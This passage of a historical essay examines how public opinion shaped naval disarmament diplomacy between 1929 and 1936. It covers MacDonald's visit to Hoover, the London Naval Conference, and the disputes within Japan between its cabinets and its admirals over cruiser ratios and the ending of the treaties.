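Both sides therefore made concessions. Britain gave up a claim to ships it did not have. The United States accepted a large fleet of British light cruisers, which it had refused to do at Geneva, and later gave up five of its planned heavy cruisers. British newspaper readers could easily have thought that only the United States had conceded. In August, just after Stimson had rejected 45 small British cruisers, the Australian and N.Z. Press Association's *Naval Disarmament*, a London cable headlined "United States now gives way", reported that Hoover would let Britain have whatever small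 cruisers it thought necessary for its trade routes.

MacDonald's promised visit helped to hurry the Americans. Vansittart, in Washington on what he called a private trip to see relatives, met Hoover twice before 11 September and warned him that British opinion would react badly if the cruiser dispute delayed the visit. Stimson did not want to announce it until he was sure of the General Board, because an unfavourable telegram afterwards would be like "slapping the Prime Minister in the face". Hoover overruled the Board on the 11th, and the two governments announced the visit the next day.

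### The crowds and the speeches

MacDonald left London on the evening of 27 September. *Concord with America*, an account from British Official Wireless, the government's overseas news service, describes thousands of people at Waterloo Station, where the minister of war lost his watch in the crush. Admirers singing "He's a Jolly Good Fellow" drowned out "The Red Flag", the Labour anthem.

In a letter excusing himself from his party's annual conference, MacDonald asked who would dare to say that success was impossible. He was more cautious with the press, saying he did not expect "spectacular developments" because the negotiations had reached the point where other countries had to join them. He took no naval expert with him to the United States, and the *Manchester Guardian* inferred from this that the British and American governments had reached full agreement and that the Admiralty had accepted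 it. The two governments had not yet settled the number of American heavy cruisers.

According to Hall, MacDonald seems to have spent the voyage thinking more about the impression he would make than about the talks. If so, his priorities were sound. New York gave him a tumultuous welcome on 4 October, and he told the crowd that Britain and the United States would pledge themselves to "common aspirations", not to an alliance. The London *Daily Chronicle* wrote that popular feeling on this scale would be an "irresistible mandate" to politicians in Washington.

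Three days later MacDonald addressed the Senate and again denied that he wanted an exclusive alliance. *The Times* reported that nobody applauded more than Borah. The senators had interrupted a debate on the Hawley-Smoot tariff bill to hear him, and the tariff later seriously harmed British trade.

MacDonald gave his most useful speech on 11 October, to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. Radio stations carried it across the United States and to Britain and the empire. He praised the American desire for peace, but he also told American voters why he could not accept fewer cruisers: the British were "a people of the sea" and would find it hard to feel secure if anyone limited their navy. The British delegates at Geneva had made much the same case with mileages and numbers of ships, but MacDonald presented it as a matter of affection and fear. *The New York Times* called the visit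 a "distinct triumph" for him personally.

### The talks at the Rapidan camp

Between the welcome in New York and the speech to the Senate, MacDonald spent about twenty-four hours at Hoover's camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia. He had expected a general conversation, but Hoover had prepared a list of difficult subjects. Stimson doubted that Hoover would "get far" with it.

Hoover, who had organized relief for millions of hungry Europeans during the war, cared most about food, and he proposed that navies let food ships pass freely in wartime. The proposal touched on belligerent rights, Britain's claim to stop neutral ships trading with an enemy. MacDonald cabled London to ask whether he could mention food ships in the final statement. The chiefs of staff and ministers objected, so MacDonald persuaded a reluctant Hoover to leave the subject out and agreed only to discuss it informally after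 the naval conference.

Hankey, the cabinet secretary, wrote in his diary that the affair "looked like a plant". He thought the Americans had given MacDonald an ovation and sprung the question on him when he was "drunk with success". Hankey believed that MacDonald would have tacitly approved the proposal without his intervention. Hankey was a fierce defender of belligerent rights and may have exaggerated his own part, but he said that MacDonald came home still enthusiastic about the idea. He thought the popular enthusiasm that MacDonald was using in public to influence the Americans was also influencing MacDonald.

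Hoover also asked for a public promise that Britain would keep no bases in the western hemisphere capable of threatening the United States. According to his memoirs, he offered to buy Bermuda, Trinidad and British Honduras as part of a war debt settlement. MacDonald did not respond. On battleships, MacDonald proposed an Admiralty scheme for smaller, longer-lived ships and resisted a complete halt to building because it would put shipyard workers out of a job. The two men agreed more easily that each country should cut its destroyers to 150,000 tons.

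Hoover hinted that he might accept eighteen heavy cruisers. MacDonald reported that the president seemed as anxious as he was to reach that number, but saw no way to do so while Britain insisted on 339,000 tons and fourteen replacements. Hoover feared speculation and wanted the figures kept confidential until the conference, so the cheering crowds did not know about the most important offer of the visit.

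### The joint statement and the "pooled" navies

The public version, *Joint Statement Following Meetings With British Prime Minister MacDonald* (1929), appeared on 9 October. In it, the two leaders declared that war between their countries was "unthinkable" and that old suspicions must "cease to influence national policy". They said they had agreed to "a parity of fleets, category by category", and trusted that they had ended competitive building between them for ever. They gave no number of cruisers, did not mention food ships, and referred to the quarrels over bases and neutral trade only as "old historical problems".

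They also appealed directly to their publics. They took the public's interest in the visit as proof that both nations wanted a closer understanding, and hoped both peoples would welcome their work as a contribution to peace by "means rooted in public opinion". But they said their policies would differ. Britain would cooperate actively with its European neighbours, while the United States would "never consent to become entangled in European diplomacy".

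David Lawrence, an American journalist, nevertheless told his readers that the two governments had in effect agreed to "pool their navies" to keep world peace. The idea had some basis, since Lord Robert Cecil had privately described the two fleets as divisions of one "great Peace Fleet". It was also a natural guess for anyone who had read that the two largest naval powers meant to exert their "moral force" together.

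Stimson denied it within two days, saying in *Secretary Stimson's Statement on Comment in the Press on MacDonald's Visit* (1929) that there had been "not a syllable of such a suggestion". The understanding was moral, not military, and rested on the Kellogg-Briand Pact, whose "sole sanction" was world public opinion. He had good reason to act quickly, because senators who had rejected the League would not accept a naval alliance with Britain, and *The New York Times* had already complained that the French saw Anglo-American friendship as a plan for domination.

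Fanning finds that French officials continued to suspect secret agreements at Rapidan, despite the denial and the American ambassador's assurance in Paris that there were none. The warmth that had helped MacDonald in New York made French officials trust him less.

### Questions in the Commons

MacDonald spent two weeks in Canada before returning to Britain on 1 November. Four days later he reported to the House of Commons, and the leaders of all three parties praised the visit. According to British Official Wireless' *American Visit*, Baldwin said he had always hoped to make such a journey himself and rejoiced that someone had done it. Hugh Dalton, a junior Foreign Office minister who did not admire MacDonald, wrote in his diary that the prime minister had earned "an eternal niche in the temple of history".

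Lloyd George, the Liberal leader, congratulated MacDonald and then asked what he had obtained, whether there was an understanding about cruisers, submarines and guns, and whether he had discussed war debts. Labour members shouted that it was the wrong time for questions. Joseph Kenworthy, who had twice pressed earlier governments to respond publicly to American proposals, now called the questions "mischievous" and said details would endanger the conference. MacDonald answered that he had not discussed debts and had promised only to consider belligerent rights.

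The exchange shows how much the visit had helped MacDonald at home. Conservatives who had publicly congratulated him could not easily attack him for accepting fifty cruisers, and Lloyd George's reasonable questions sounded churlish. In 1927 Churchill and Beatty had persuaded a Conservative cabinet to reject a compromise. Anyone at the Admiralty who wanted to block one in 1929 would have found few allies in Parliament.

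### The London conference

King George V opened the conference in January 1930. MacDonald led the British delegation and soon settled the main Anglo-American dispute. On 3 February he told Stimson that the Admiralty would not accept 21 American heavy cruisers, and he later agreed to 18. The American delegates voted to accept the next day. They feared that a higher figure would lead Japan, and then Australia and New Zealand, to ask for more ships. The treaty also allowed the United States to stop at 15 heavy cruisers and build light ones until its total matched Britain's 339,000 tons. MacDonald dropped his objection to a long halt in battleship building, despite what he had told Hoover about unemployment.

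MacDonald used opinion in these talks as well. On 11 February the British proposed a limit on the size of light cruisers. MacDonald told Stimson that he wanted to prevent a new race in these ships, but might have to increase British tonnage because of attacks in Parliament and the press. Stimson refused the size limit, but concluded that he could not press MacDonald to reduce the number or total tonnage of British cruisers. A hostile press had given MacDonald some of the bargaining strength that Schelling describes. Stimson knew that the government had no majority, which made the political danger to MacDonald easy to believe.

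British peace groups pressed MacDonald much less than American groups pressed Hoover. In early February an American women's committee on the causes of war presented a petition to him, joined by the Women's Peace Crusade, which represented eighteen British organizations. There is no sign that it changed his policy. Kathleen Courtney, who led the British branch of the Women's International League, had told an American colleague during the earlier campaign against the cruiser bill that petitions were out of favour in Britain. Her members had organized one badly a couple of years before, and it had "queered the pitch". The groups asked for the greatest possible reduction and did not discuss tonnage or guns.

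MacDonald was sincere when he spoke publicly of peace, but his diary, as *Britain's Policy-Making Elite* describes it, shows that he was also thinking about the budget and the fleet. On Christmas Eve 1929 he was deeply depressed about unemployment and hoped that money saved on ships would help, provided that limitation did not weaken British security. His entries for February 1930 express annoyance and distress that France and Italy could not find common ground.

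### The French and Italian refusal

Italy demanded a navy equal to France's. The French refused because they had to defend Atlantic and Asian interests as well as the Mediterranean, and because they increasingly feared Italy. Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, said that if he accepted the French terms he would be shot at the first station across the border. On 12 February the French claimed the right to build ten heavy cruisers. If France built enough to stay ahead of Italy, Britain would need more ships too, and its bargain with the United States would collapse.

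The French premier, André Tardieu, wanted a security agreement in return for any limits. In a memorandum prepared for the conference, French officials observed that MacDonald, and to a lesser extent Hoover, had staked a great deal on success, whereas French leaders had not: "politically we do not need success at any price." MacDonald's publicity had made him popular, but it had also shown the French how badly he needed a treaty. Putnam expects this weakness in a leader whose constituents are eager for an agreement.

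The dispute came to centre on the consultative pact, a promise to confer that American peace groups also wanted. Henderson favoured it, but MacDonald did not. He argued that most British people opposed closer ties to France, especially if the navy might have to enforce them with a blockade, and he feared that many would mistake a promise to consult for an alliance. The French then announced that consultation would not be enough and that they needed a British promise of assistance.

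MacDonald may have exaggerated the firmness of British opinion as an excuse. He had no measure of it, and his irritation with the French suggests that he shared the reluctance he attributed to the public. But his plea was plausible, because Baldwin's government had also refused the sort of guarantee France wanted, and Fanning thinks that Parliament would not have permitted one. The same memories of the war that made people want fewer warships made them dislike any promise that might lead to another war in Europe. Peace opinion therefore supported an agreement with the Americans, who asked for no military promises, but hindered one with the French, who wanted a guarantee.

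MacDonald made a last attempt in March. Briand left London on the 21st, and around midnight an agitated MacDonald telephoned Stimson, who agreed to meet him and Henderson. Stimson offered to accept a limited consultative agreement if Britain gave France guarantees. Hoover rejected this because he feared the Senate, and without American support MacDonald could not persuade his cabinet to consider a pact. Both governments thought their own people would resent such a commitment, and each was waiting for the other to make one.

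France and Italy signed the general parts of the treaty on 22 April but not the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain obtained an "escalator clause", which let a signatory build beyond its limits if a country outside the agreement built enough to threaten it.

### Why the appeal failed in Paris and Rome

MacDonald's popularity could influence the Admiralty because the admirals depended on Parliament, and Washington because Hoover already wanted a treaty and needed the Senate's votes. French politicians had very little to gain from it. Disarmament had less support in France than in Britain or the United States, and the French had been building many ships since 1928. Tardieu led a weak coalition, which fell during the conference, and he had more to fear from conceding parity to Italy than from disappointing foreign newspapers. Mussolini's dictatorship controlled the Italian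 press, so MacDonald had almost no way to reach Italian voters, who could not remove their government in any case.

The British had also treated the French carelessly. In August 1929 Philip Snowden, the chancellor of the exchequer, had dismissed French claims at a conference on German reparations and demanded a larger share for Britain. Henderson then announced that British troops would leave the Rhineland. The French noticed that MacDonald gave priority to the Americans.

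Britain and the United States also could not easily threaten to blame France for wrecking the whole negotiation. As early as June 1929, MacDonald had written that if five powers could not agree, three of them should immediately make a treaty. This was a sensible precaution, but it made a French refusal less damaging for everyone, including the French. Briand had been in a similar position over submarines in December 1921, when the battleship agreement was already safe.

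### What changed after Baldwin

MacDonald's contemporaries gave him much of the credit for ending the Anglo-American quarrel. McKercher (1992), in *From Enmity to Cooperation*, accepts that Labour played a crucial part but argues that relations had begun to improve under Baldwin. In late 1927 Chamberlain persuaded the cabinet, against the wishes of its most pro-navy members, to set up an inquiry into belligerent rights. In the summer of 1928 Baldwin told Howard, his ambassador in Washington, that he wanted to visit the United States after the general election. By February 1929 British and American diplomats were privately discussing the trip.

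Other evidence supports McKercher. Chamberlain suggested in a speech in January 1929 that Britain could accept naval equality with the United States, and in April Baldwin told Kellogg that he thought a formula for comparing fleets could lead to an agreement. The visit that made MacDonald famous was therefore partly Baldwin's idea as well as Hoover's. MacDonald inherited a better atmosphere, but none of this shows that the Conservatives would have come down to fifty cruisers, as he did. The Admiralty moved from seventy only after the Conservatives lost office, and a re-elected Baldwin might still have had Churchill in his cabinet.

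Greg Kennedy, in *Britain's Policy-Making Elite*, argues that British leaders worried less about warships than about debts, tariffs, oil, the value of the pound and belligerent rights, any of which might start a serious international quarrel. They treated naval talks as "a form of currency" with which to gain goodwill and protect Britain's place at the centre of the world economy. This helps to explain why MacDonald cared more about the mood of the visit than about carrying a draft agreement. If he was seeking economic concessions, he got few in 1929. He did not raise the debts, and the senators who had cheered him resumed work on their tariff.

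In *The Militant* (1929), an American Trotskyist newspaper, Max Shachtman offered a cruder economic explanation. He mocked the "lyrical extravaganzas" of the press and maintained that Wall Street had forced a weakened Britain to cut its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty. American wealth did matter, because Britain could not have won a building race. But the United States was already much richer in 1927, when the British cabinet refused to compromise, so wealth alone cannot explain why the government gave way two years later. Hall thinks that the language of parity allowed Britain to yield naval supremacy with little friction and almost without anyone noticing. Michael Hall (1990), in *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, similarly sees a "new realism" on both sides by the time of the London conference.

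The political scientist Cecelia Lynch gives peace movements a larger role, arguing that they shaped what governments could defend in public even when they did not dictate policy. Signs of this appeared before MacDonald took office. In April 1927 Lord Salisbury, a Conservative minister, told colleagues there were good reasons to refuse one principle under discussion in the League's disarmament talks, but that refusal might be "impolitic" because of public opinion, particularly in England. After Cecil resigned that summer, the *New Statesman* suggested that Bridgeman should retire and take "his ridiculous cruiser programme with him". Because critics had already discredited the figure of seventy cruisers, MacDonald could offer fewer without seeming reckless.

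Lynch's argument fits the British case better than the idea that petitions changed ministers' minds. The League of Nations Union relied on the government's approval and money, and MacDonald faced little agitation from peace groups during the conference. Those groups had helped to discredit the old cruiser figure, but MacDonald took the new one from a calculation of how many cruisers would still be fit for service in 1936.

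## Japan's cabinets and admirals, 1921–1936

A Japanese prime minister who wanted a naval treaty had to win over his own navy as well as foreign governments. Article 11 of the 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 let him fix their organization and peacetime strength. The emperor acted on advice in practice, but the constitution did not make clear whose. The navy minister, a senior officer, sat in the cabinet and dealt with budgets and ships. The chief of the Navy General Staff planned for war and could take his views directly to the emperor. If the navy minister resigned and no other admiral would replace him, the cabinet could not survive.

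The Diet voted on money but not on treaties, which went to the Privy Council, a body of appointed elders who advised the emperor. The navy's consent therefore counted as ratification in Putnam's sense, although no law required the admirals to vote. But the navy was seldom united. Its minister had to bargain with his colleagues for money and could see how a treaty might be useful, while the staff officers thought mainly about how to beat the American fleet.

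Hara Kei, prime minister from 1918 to 1921, hoped to use these divisions to win at least one of the two services as an ally. According to Fanning, he thought a naval agreement might bring his cabinet closer to the admirals and reduce the army's power to meddle in foreign affairs.

### Ozaki's campaign and Katō's decision

Ozaki Yukio was a veteran liberal who, as mayor of Tokyo, had sent Washington its cherry trees. In February 1921, two months after Borah's first resolution, he asked the lower house of the Diet to call for a naval agreement with Britain and the United States. It rejected the proposal by 285 to 38. He then toured the country, handing out postcards at his meetings for people to return with their opinions. More than nine in ten of the roughly 30,000 replies favoured limitation. The people who came to hear Ozaki were not a representative sample, but newspapers could now cite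 the result against the Diet's vote.

Fanning credits the campaign with persuading more politicians to call for talks. Hara also had his own reasons to accept Harding's invitation. Diplomacy alone had not calmed American worries about his building programme, the alliance with Britain would soon expire, and he did not want the other two powers to meet without Japan. Ozaki probably made it easier for Hara to accept but did not force him to.

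Hara chose his navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, to lead the delegation and ran the Navy Ministry himself while Katō was away. An assassin killed Hara on 4 November, eight days before Hughes proposed the American plan. When Katō heard the plan, he had more authority over the navy than anyone in Tokyo.

Katō already thought that Japan was spending too much. Papers Past's *Armament Problem* reports that in October a "Count Kato" of the Japanese delegation, presumably the admiral, told reporters that the country's finances would not allow large sums for the navy. After Hughes spoke, Katō quickly concluded that Japan had to accept the plan in principle. He feared that the world would blame Japan for wrecking a popular conference if he refused. In December he dictated a message to a staff officer, Hori Teikichi, for his deputy in Tokyo. Katō argued that national defence was not the business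 of military men alone and that a country without money could not make war. He reasoned that Japan had to avoid war with the United States, its most likely enemy, because no other country could lend Japan enough to fight a great war.

Katō was writing to colleagues who needed persuading, and he may have stressed the arguments most likely to move them. Still, cost and the risk of blame together pushed him towards accepting 60 per cent. He could have cut costs by building more slowly, without agreeing to that ratio, but the cheering for Hughes's plan made an open refusal dangerous. He therefore looked for something that would make the ratio tolerable.

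According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, the promise not to build new fortifications on Pacific islands improved Japan's odds without adding a ship, because an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker. Katō could therefore tell his navy that he had repaired much of the damage.

Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation to the minister, wanted 70 per cent. When the minister accepted 60, Katō Kanji swore that "war with America starts today!" The minister was the senior officer and had himself won the money for the big fleet he was now giving up, so he could overrule Katō Kanji, and nobody could plausibly dismiss him as a civilian who did not understand ships.

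The main opposition party did not exploit the quarrel. In January 1922 its leader, Viscount Katō Takaaki, who was not related to either admiral, told his members that he saw no reason to condemn the conference, though he regretted its treatment of the British alliance, according to Papers Past's *Washington Conference*. In March Admiral Katō Tomosaburō told the cabinet that Japan must change its diplomacy to fit the treaties. He called Hughes's offer the "most statesmanlike coup" that any nation had made, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan and the World* (1922). He became prime minister that June and encouraged officers who supported the treaty, but he died in 1923. Katō Kanji then gathered the treaty's opponents around him.

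### The demand for 70 per cent

Katō Kanji wanted the Japanese delegates at Geneva in 1927 to win a 70 per cent ratio in the smaller classes of ship or go home, but the cabinet would not commit itself to this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American admiral Hilary Jones gave Katō a useful grievance on the eve of the conference by threatening the Japanese with a shipbuilding race backed by America's "unlimited wealth" unless they accepted 60 per cent.

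By 1929 Katō Kanji was chief of the Navy General Staff and was determined to deny the next delegation such freedom. He ran a press campaign for 70 per cent, pressed the cabinet to commit to it absolutely, and added hard-liners to the delegation, including Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. The cabinet adopted the figure as its aim. This was the tactic Schelling describes, but he used it to constrain his own prime minister at least as much as to warn the Americans.

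Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had taken office in July 1929, wanted to cut government spending and return the yen to the gold standard. He ran a publicity campaign of radio talks and leaflets asking the public to be thrifty. His foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, believed in cooperation with Britain and the United States. A naval treaty suited both policies because it would save money and maintain good relations with both countries.

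Hamaguchi called an election for 20 February 1930, a month after the London conference opened. His party, the Minseitō, won 273 of the 466 seats, and the rival Seiyūkai won 174. Voters were thinking mainly about the economy, so the result did not clearly show what they thought about cruisers. But his majority made it hard for the Diet to bring Hamaguchi down when he had to make an unpopular choice a few weeks later.

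### The compromise in London

Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo and Senator David Reed worked out the treaty's terms, including its tonnages, in private after the formal sessions deadlocked.

| Class | United States | Japan | Japan as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
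| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100.0% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan's total was 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent of the American total, a gap smaller than one large destroyer. In heavy cruisers the shortfall was 17,600 tons, almost two ships. Reed and Matsudaira softened this by having the Americans delay their last three heavy cruisers. At the end of 1935 the United States would have only fifteen, so Japan's twelve would amount to 72 per cent of the American tonnage. The proportion would then fall each year until the last American ship was ready in 1938, but the treaty expired at the end of 1936, before most of that decline. Hamaguchi could therefore say that Japan had very nearly got what it asked for, while Katō Kanji could say that it had accepted 60 per cent in the ships that mattered most.

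Japan's commitment to 70 per cent had some effect on the Americans, who conceded it in everything except heavy cruisers. But Japan's bargaining position was less secret than its delegates supposed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Stimson had stopped American code-breaking in 1929, but the British were reading both countries' cables at the conference and knew what each delegation most wanted.

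Katō Kanji explained his objections to Hamaguchi at a meeting in Tokyo. According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, two of them were that Japan would have only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers and could build no new submarines before 1936. He added that Japan had already conceded a great deal by giving up parity and asking for just 70 per cent, so it was now the Americans' turn. Few people outside Japan saw 70 per cent as a concession, but Katō had spent months telling newspapers that it was the minimum for national safety, so he could hardly describe it any other way.

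Hamaguchi replied that a breakdown would endanger international stability and start an arms race that Japan could not win. In London, Stimson hinted that Britain and the United States would make a treaty without Japan. Hamaguchi then sought an audience with the emperor, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty quickly for the sake of world peace. Katō Kanji had to give way, and on 1 April the cabinet accepted the terms. The news caused a fistfight within the Japanese delegation in London.

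### The quarrel over supreme command

The treaty's opponents now changed their argument. In late April the Seiyūkai's leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and his colleague Hatoyama Ichirō told the Diet that the cabinet had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by settling the size of the fleet against the advice of the Navy General Staff. This was a surprising argument from party politicians, because Hara had belonged to the Seiyūkai and a stronger staff would weaken any cabinet that Inukai might lead.

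The government's defenders, notably the constitutional scholar Minobe Tatsukichi, argued that Article 11 covered command in the field, on which the staff advised the emperor, while Article 12 covered the strength of the fleet, for which the cabinet was responsible because it had to find the money. The staff answered that nobody could plan a war without knowing the number of ships, so the cabinet needed its agreement. Both readings were defensible. The question had hardly arisen in 1922, because the navy minister had negotiated the treaty himself and the staff had deferred to him. But in 1930 the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, was in London, and Hamaguchi, a civilian, was running the ministry.

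Hamaguchi avoided a full constitutional debate. He told the Diet that his government took responsibility for national defence and had considered the navy's views. In June Katō Kanji submitted his resignation directly to the emperor and lost his post. The senior admirals then agreed to support the treaty if the government made up for its defects with aircraft and other weapons that it did not limit. Hamaguchi had promised taxpayers savings, but most of the money the treaty saved eventually went back to the navy, and a smaller part went to tax cuts.

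The Privy Council did not approve the treaty until October. To win its approval, Hamaguchi needed help from the emperor, one of the navy's most senior officers and Prince Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Most large newspapers supported him. Six weeks after the council's approval, a young nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died of the wound in August 1931.

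Peace opinion had helped Hamaguchi, but mostly in the form of a wish for lower taxes. He wanted economy and good relations with the Americans before he asked voters to support them, so he was not simply following opinion. The newspapers and the election, in which the Minseitō won 273 seats, strengthened him against the Diet and the Privy Council. They could not protect him from an assassin or end resentment in the navy, where some officers still thought that politicians had tricked the emperor.

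Inukai became prime minister in December 1931. The following May, young naval officers murdered him in his official residence, and no party leader headed another cabinet before the war. Katō Kanji continued to oppose the treaty from inside the bureaucracy, and his allies gradually drove its supporters out of influential posts. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, retired several of them. Hori Teikichi, who had taken down Katō Tomosaburō's message in Washington, saw his naval career ended in December 1934.

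### The plan to "enlighten" the public

By 1934 Japan had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and the navy had replaced its demand for 70 per cent with one for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three large navies. In September the government decided to end the Washington treaty. The Dominion's *Japan's Naval Policy* (1934) reported from New Zealand on systematic efforts in Japan to mobilize opinion for parity. The paper said the London treaty had been a setback for the militarists when they were out of public favour. It also suggested that Tokyo was arranging its diplomacy so it could blame others for a breakdown.

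Documents that Allied prosecutors gathered after the war support both suspicions. A file catalogued under the Japanese Board of Information's *Official Announcements Concerning Foreign Relations* (1943) contains a plan, dated 12 October 1934, for the "enlightenment and guidance of public opinion" on the coming naval talks. Officials were to work through journalists, lecturers, broadcasts, films and pamphlets, and to avoid banning articles where they could. But each ministry was to prevent the publication of speeches that mentioned disagreements between ministries or "disunity of internal public opinion".

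The planners wanted to present Japan as the country that favoured disarmament. They wrote that Japan's claim was "not the expansion of armaments but the reduction of armaments", and that the powers with the largest fleets should cut first. They argued that a common limit would let every country defend itself and leave none strong enough to attack. The proposal had some logic, because an American fleet that could not cross the Pacific in strength would threaten Japan less. But it would also have left Japan in command of the western Pacific, where its army had just seized a large part of China.

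The navy added confidential notes that set out different messages for different audiences. It wanted foreigners to learn that Japan protected the peace of the East and therefore everyone's trade. It wanted the Japanese people to understand that the country's future depended on its navy, and that they should not fear a building race because the authorities could look after national defence by independent measures. It also recommended warning the public early against "foreign tricks", since foreign propaganda might grow violent as the talks reached their climax.

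The government was almost certainly mobilizing opinion, because it had settled its policy before it adopted this plan, and the plan dealt with how to explain the policy, not whether the public wanted it. Many Japanese probably did want parity by then, but officials confident of unanimous support would have had less reason to hide disagreement.

Some ministers were less rigid than the newspapers. In September the former diplomat Yoshida Shigeru brought the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, a private message from Foreign Minister Hirota Kōki. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that Hirota could not speak for himself until the navy had made its plans, and that he hoped the tone of the press would not mislead the Americans. Yoshida added that Saionji had chosen Admiral Okada Keisuke as prime minister because Okada had helped to rescue the London treaty in 1930.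 Later that month, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Hirota himself suggested that after the treaty lapsed the powers might agree not to increase their total tonnage beyond its level on 1 January 1937.

Hirota had an interest in sounding flexible, and nothing came of his hopes, but his message illustrates a weakness in the navy's publicity. The campaign made parity harder to abandon at home. That might have strengthened Japan's bargaining position if foreign governments had believed that Japan would settle for slightly less, as Hirota was privately telling them it might.

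### The contest over blame

When preliminary talks resumed in London in October 1934, each government expected them to fail and thought about how the failure would look. The Japanese had to promise to end the treaty to satisfy people at home, while appearing undecided to escape blame abroad. Yamamoto, who led the naval side of the delegation, announced on his way through the United States that Japan would denounce the treaty. The American delegate Norman Davis reported that Ambassador Matsudaira then told Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, not to take this too literally. On 24 November the ambassador in Washington, Saitō Hiroshi, told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan would give notice "regardless" of what happened in London, according to a cable on Papers Past.

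American officials read the Japanese publicity as preparation for a walk-out. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* summarises Washington's view on 25 October that Tokyo hoped to look as if other countries' indifference to Japan's defence had driven it to leave. Grew warned that the Japanese press was already describing the Americans as the only obstacle. If the talks failed, he expected the Japanese to blame the United States "squarely and probably exclusively". The department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation* passed this on to Davis on 31 October. It also advised against telling reporters what the Americans might do after a failure, because newspapers had just carried an alleged American warning about fortifying Pacific islands and Japanese editors would have used any such threat.

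As a compromise on prestige, the British offered a treaty whose preamble would recognize every country's equal sovereign rights while each navy stayed at about its existing level, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Matsudaira answered that Japan wanted more than "shadow without substance", though he also told Simon that Japan would never build up to the limit if the powers granted parity in principle. But Saitō had told reporters that equality must be real and not theoretical. The Americans could not know which man to believe, and they did not want to concede parity in principle.

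Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, wanted no compromise. In a telegram of 22 November, he argued that Britain and the United States should show no further eagerness for a new treaty. The Japanese would then have to denounce the old one "solely on their own responsibility", according to a paraphrase published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*. Hull expected the Japanese to come back and ask for talks within a reasonably short time. He nevertheless told Davis not to reject definitely the British search for a "middle course", according to the State Department's list of papers.

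Davis met Prime Minister MacDonald and Simon the next day. The American minutes, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), show that the two governments saw the problem differently. Davis thought it essential that the Japanese delegates go home with nothing, or the militarists would claim a diplomatic victory. American newspapers were accusing his delegation of lingering in London to make concessions. The British, by contrast, had to convince their public that they had given Japan every reasonable chance. Simon wanted to make sure nobody could blame his government for "bringing the house down on top of it".

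Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office offered a different reason for patience. He asked the Americans to imagine a moderate in Japan arguing that a complete break would drive Britain and the United States together. The moderate could make this argument only while the two countries had not yet combined, and an open Anglo-American front would also confirm the extremists' claims. MacDonald added that the Japanese needed concessions less than proof that Yamamoto had stood his ground to the end.

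Simon also reported that Matsudaira had asked him in confidence whether Japan really had to denounce the treaty alone. Simon replied that Britain would not join in. In early December the Japanese asked France and Italy similar questions, and both refused. Tokyo evidently disliked being isolated, which gives some support to Hull's belief that it was worth making clear who was responsible for ending the treaty.

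On 6 December Davis took the American case to the public in a speech to American correspondents in London. TIME's *International Words of Warning* called it a "naval depth bomb" and said only a miracle could now save the treaty. The next day, according to the summary in the U.S. State Department's list, Roosevelt approved continuing the talks until the end of the month if necessary, because that would put the "onus of denunciation" on the Japanese. Hull had earlier wanted to stop the talks for the same reason.

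The three delegations adjourned on 19 December and blamed nobody in their joint statement. They said that all three governments still favoured limitation and needed time to consult at home, according to *Hope Not Abandoned* (Papers Past). Davis then advised Hull not to rebuke Japan at the moment it gave notice. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he warned against "tying a can on Japan" for something it had a legal right to do. Hull replied that he could not stay silent, because Saitō was going to hand out a 1,200-word defence of the Japanese position with the notice. On 29 December Hull expressed "genuine regret" and acknowledged that any nation could decline to renew a treaty (U.S. State Department, *Statement by the Secretary of State*, 1934).

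The Americans succeeded in making Japan give notice alone, but they were less successful in making other people disapprove. Each government had persuaded mainly its own people. The French refused to join in the denunciation, but in January they annoyed Hull by sending Washington a note criticizing the treaty. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *American Opposition* (1934), the Japanese public believed that its government had offered a smaller and cheaper fleet and that "unwavering American opposition" had caused the deadlock.

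When the full conference met in December 1935, the U.S. government again wanted the record to be clear. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* shows that in January it asked Davis to find out whether Japan would agree to anything without a common upper limit, while some British officials resisted an early end to the talks. Japan's delegates left on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute's history quotes the *Washington Post*, which found "no cause for excitement", and the *Los Angeles Times*, which wrote "So now for a naval race!" Katō Tomosaburō had feared blame in 1921 because people in many countries wanted a treaty and would have resented its loss. By 1936 fewer people wanted one, so the Japanese government had less reason to fear being blamed.

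### Whether foreign publicity helped the moderates

Foreign peace opinion helped Japan's leaders reach agreement in the short term, at least in 1921. Hughes's speech gave Katō Tomosaburō an urgent reason to accept a ratio that his experts opposed, and he had the rank to make them obey. In 1930 the useful foreign pressure was Stimson's hint of a separate treaty, which Hamaguchi could cite as a reason to settle. Speeches and crowds in New York mattered less to Hamaguchi than his parliamentary majority and the emperor's support.

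Over the longer term the treaties gave their opponents a grievance. Even Japanese readers who knew nothing about ships could see that three was less than five. By 1934 the navy was calling the ratio "discriminating" and a standing threat to peace in its propaganda notes. Foreign publicity was only partly responsible for the resentment. Hughes announced the ratio dramatically, but the Japanese would have learned it from the treaty anyway, and many would have resented it then. A quieter negotiation might have spared Katō Kanji the feeling of a public defeat, but it would not have given him the 70 per cent he wanted.

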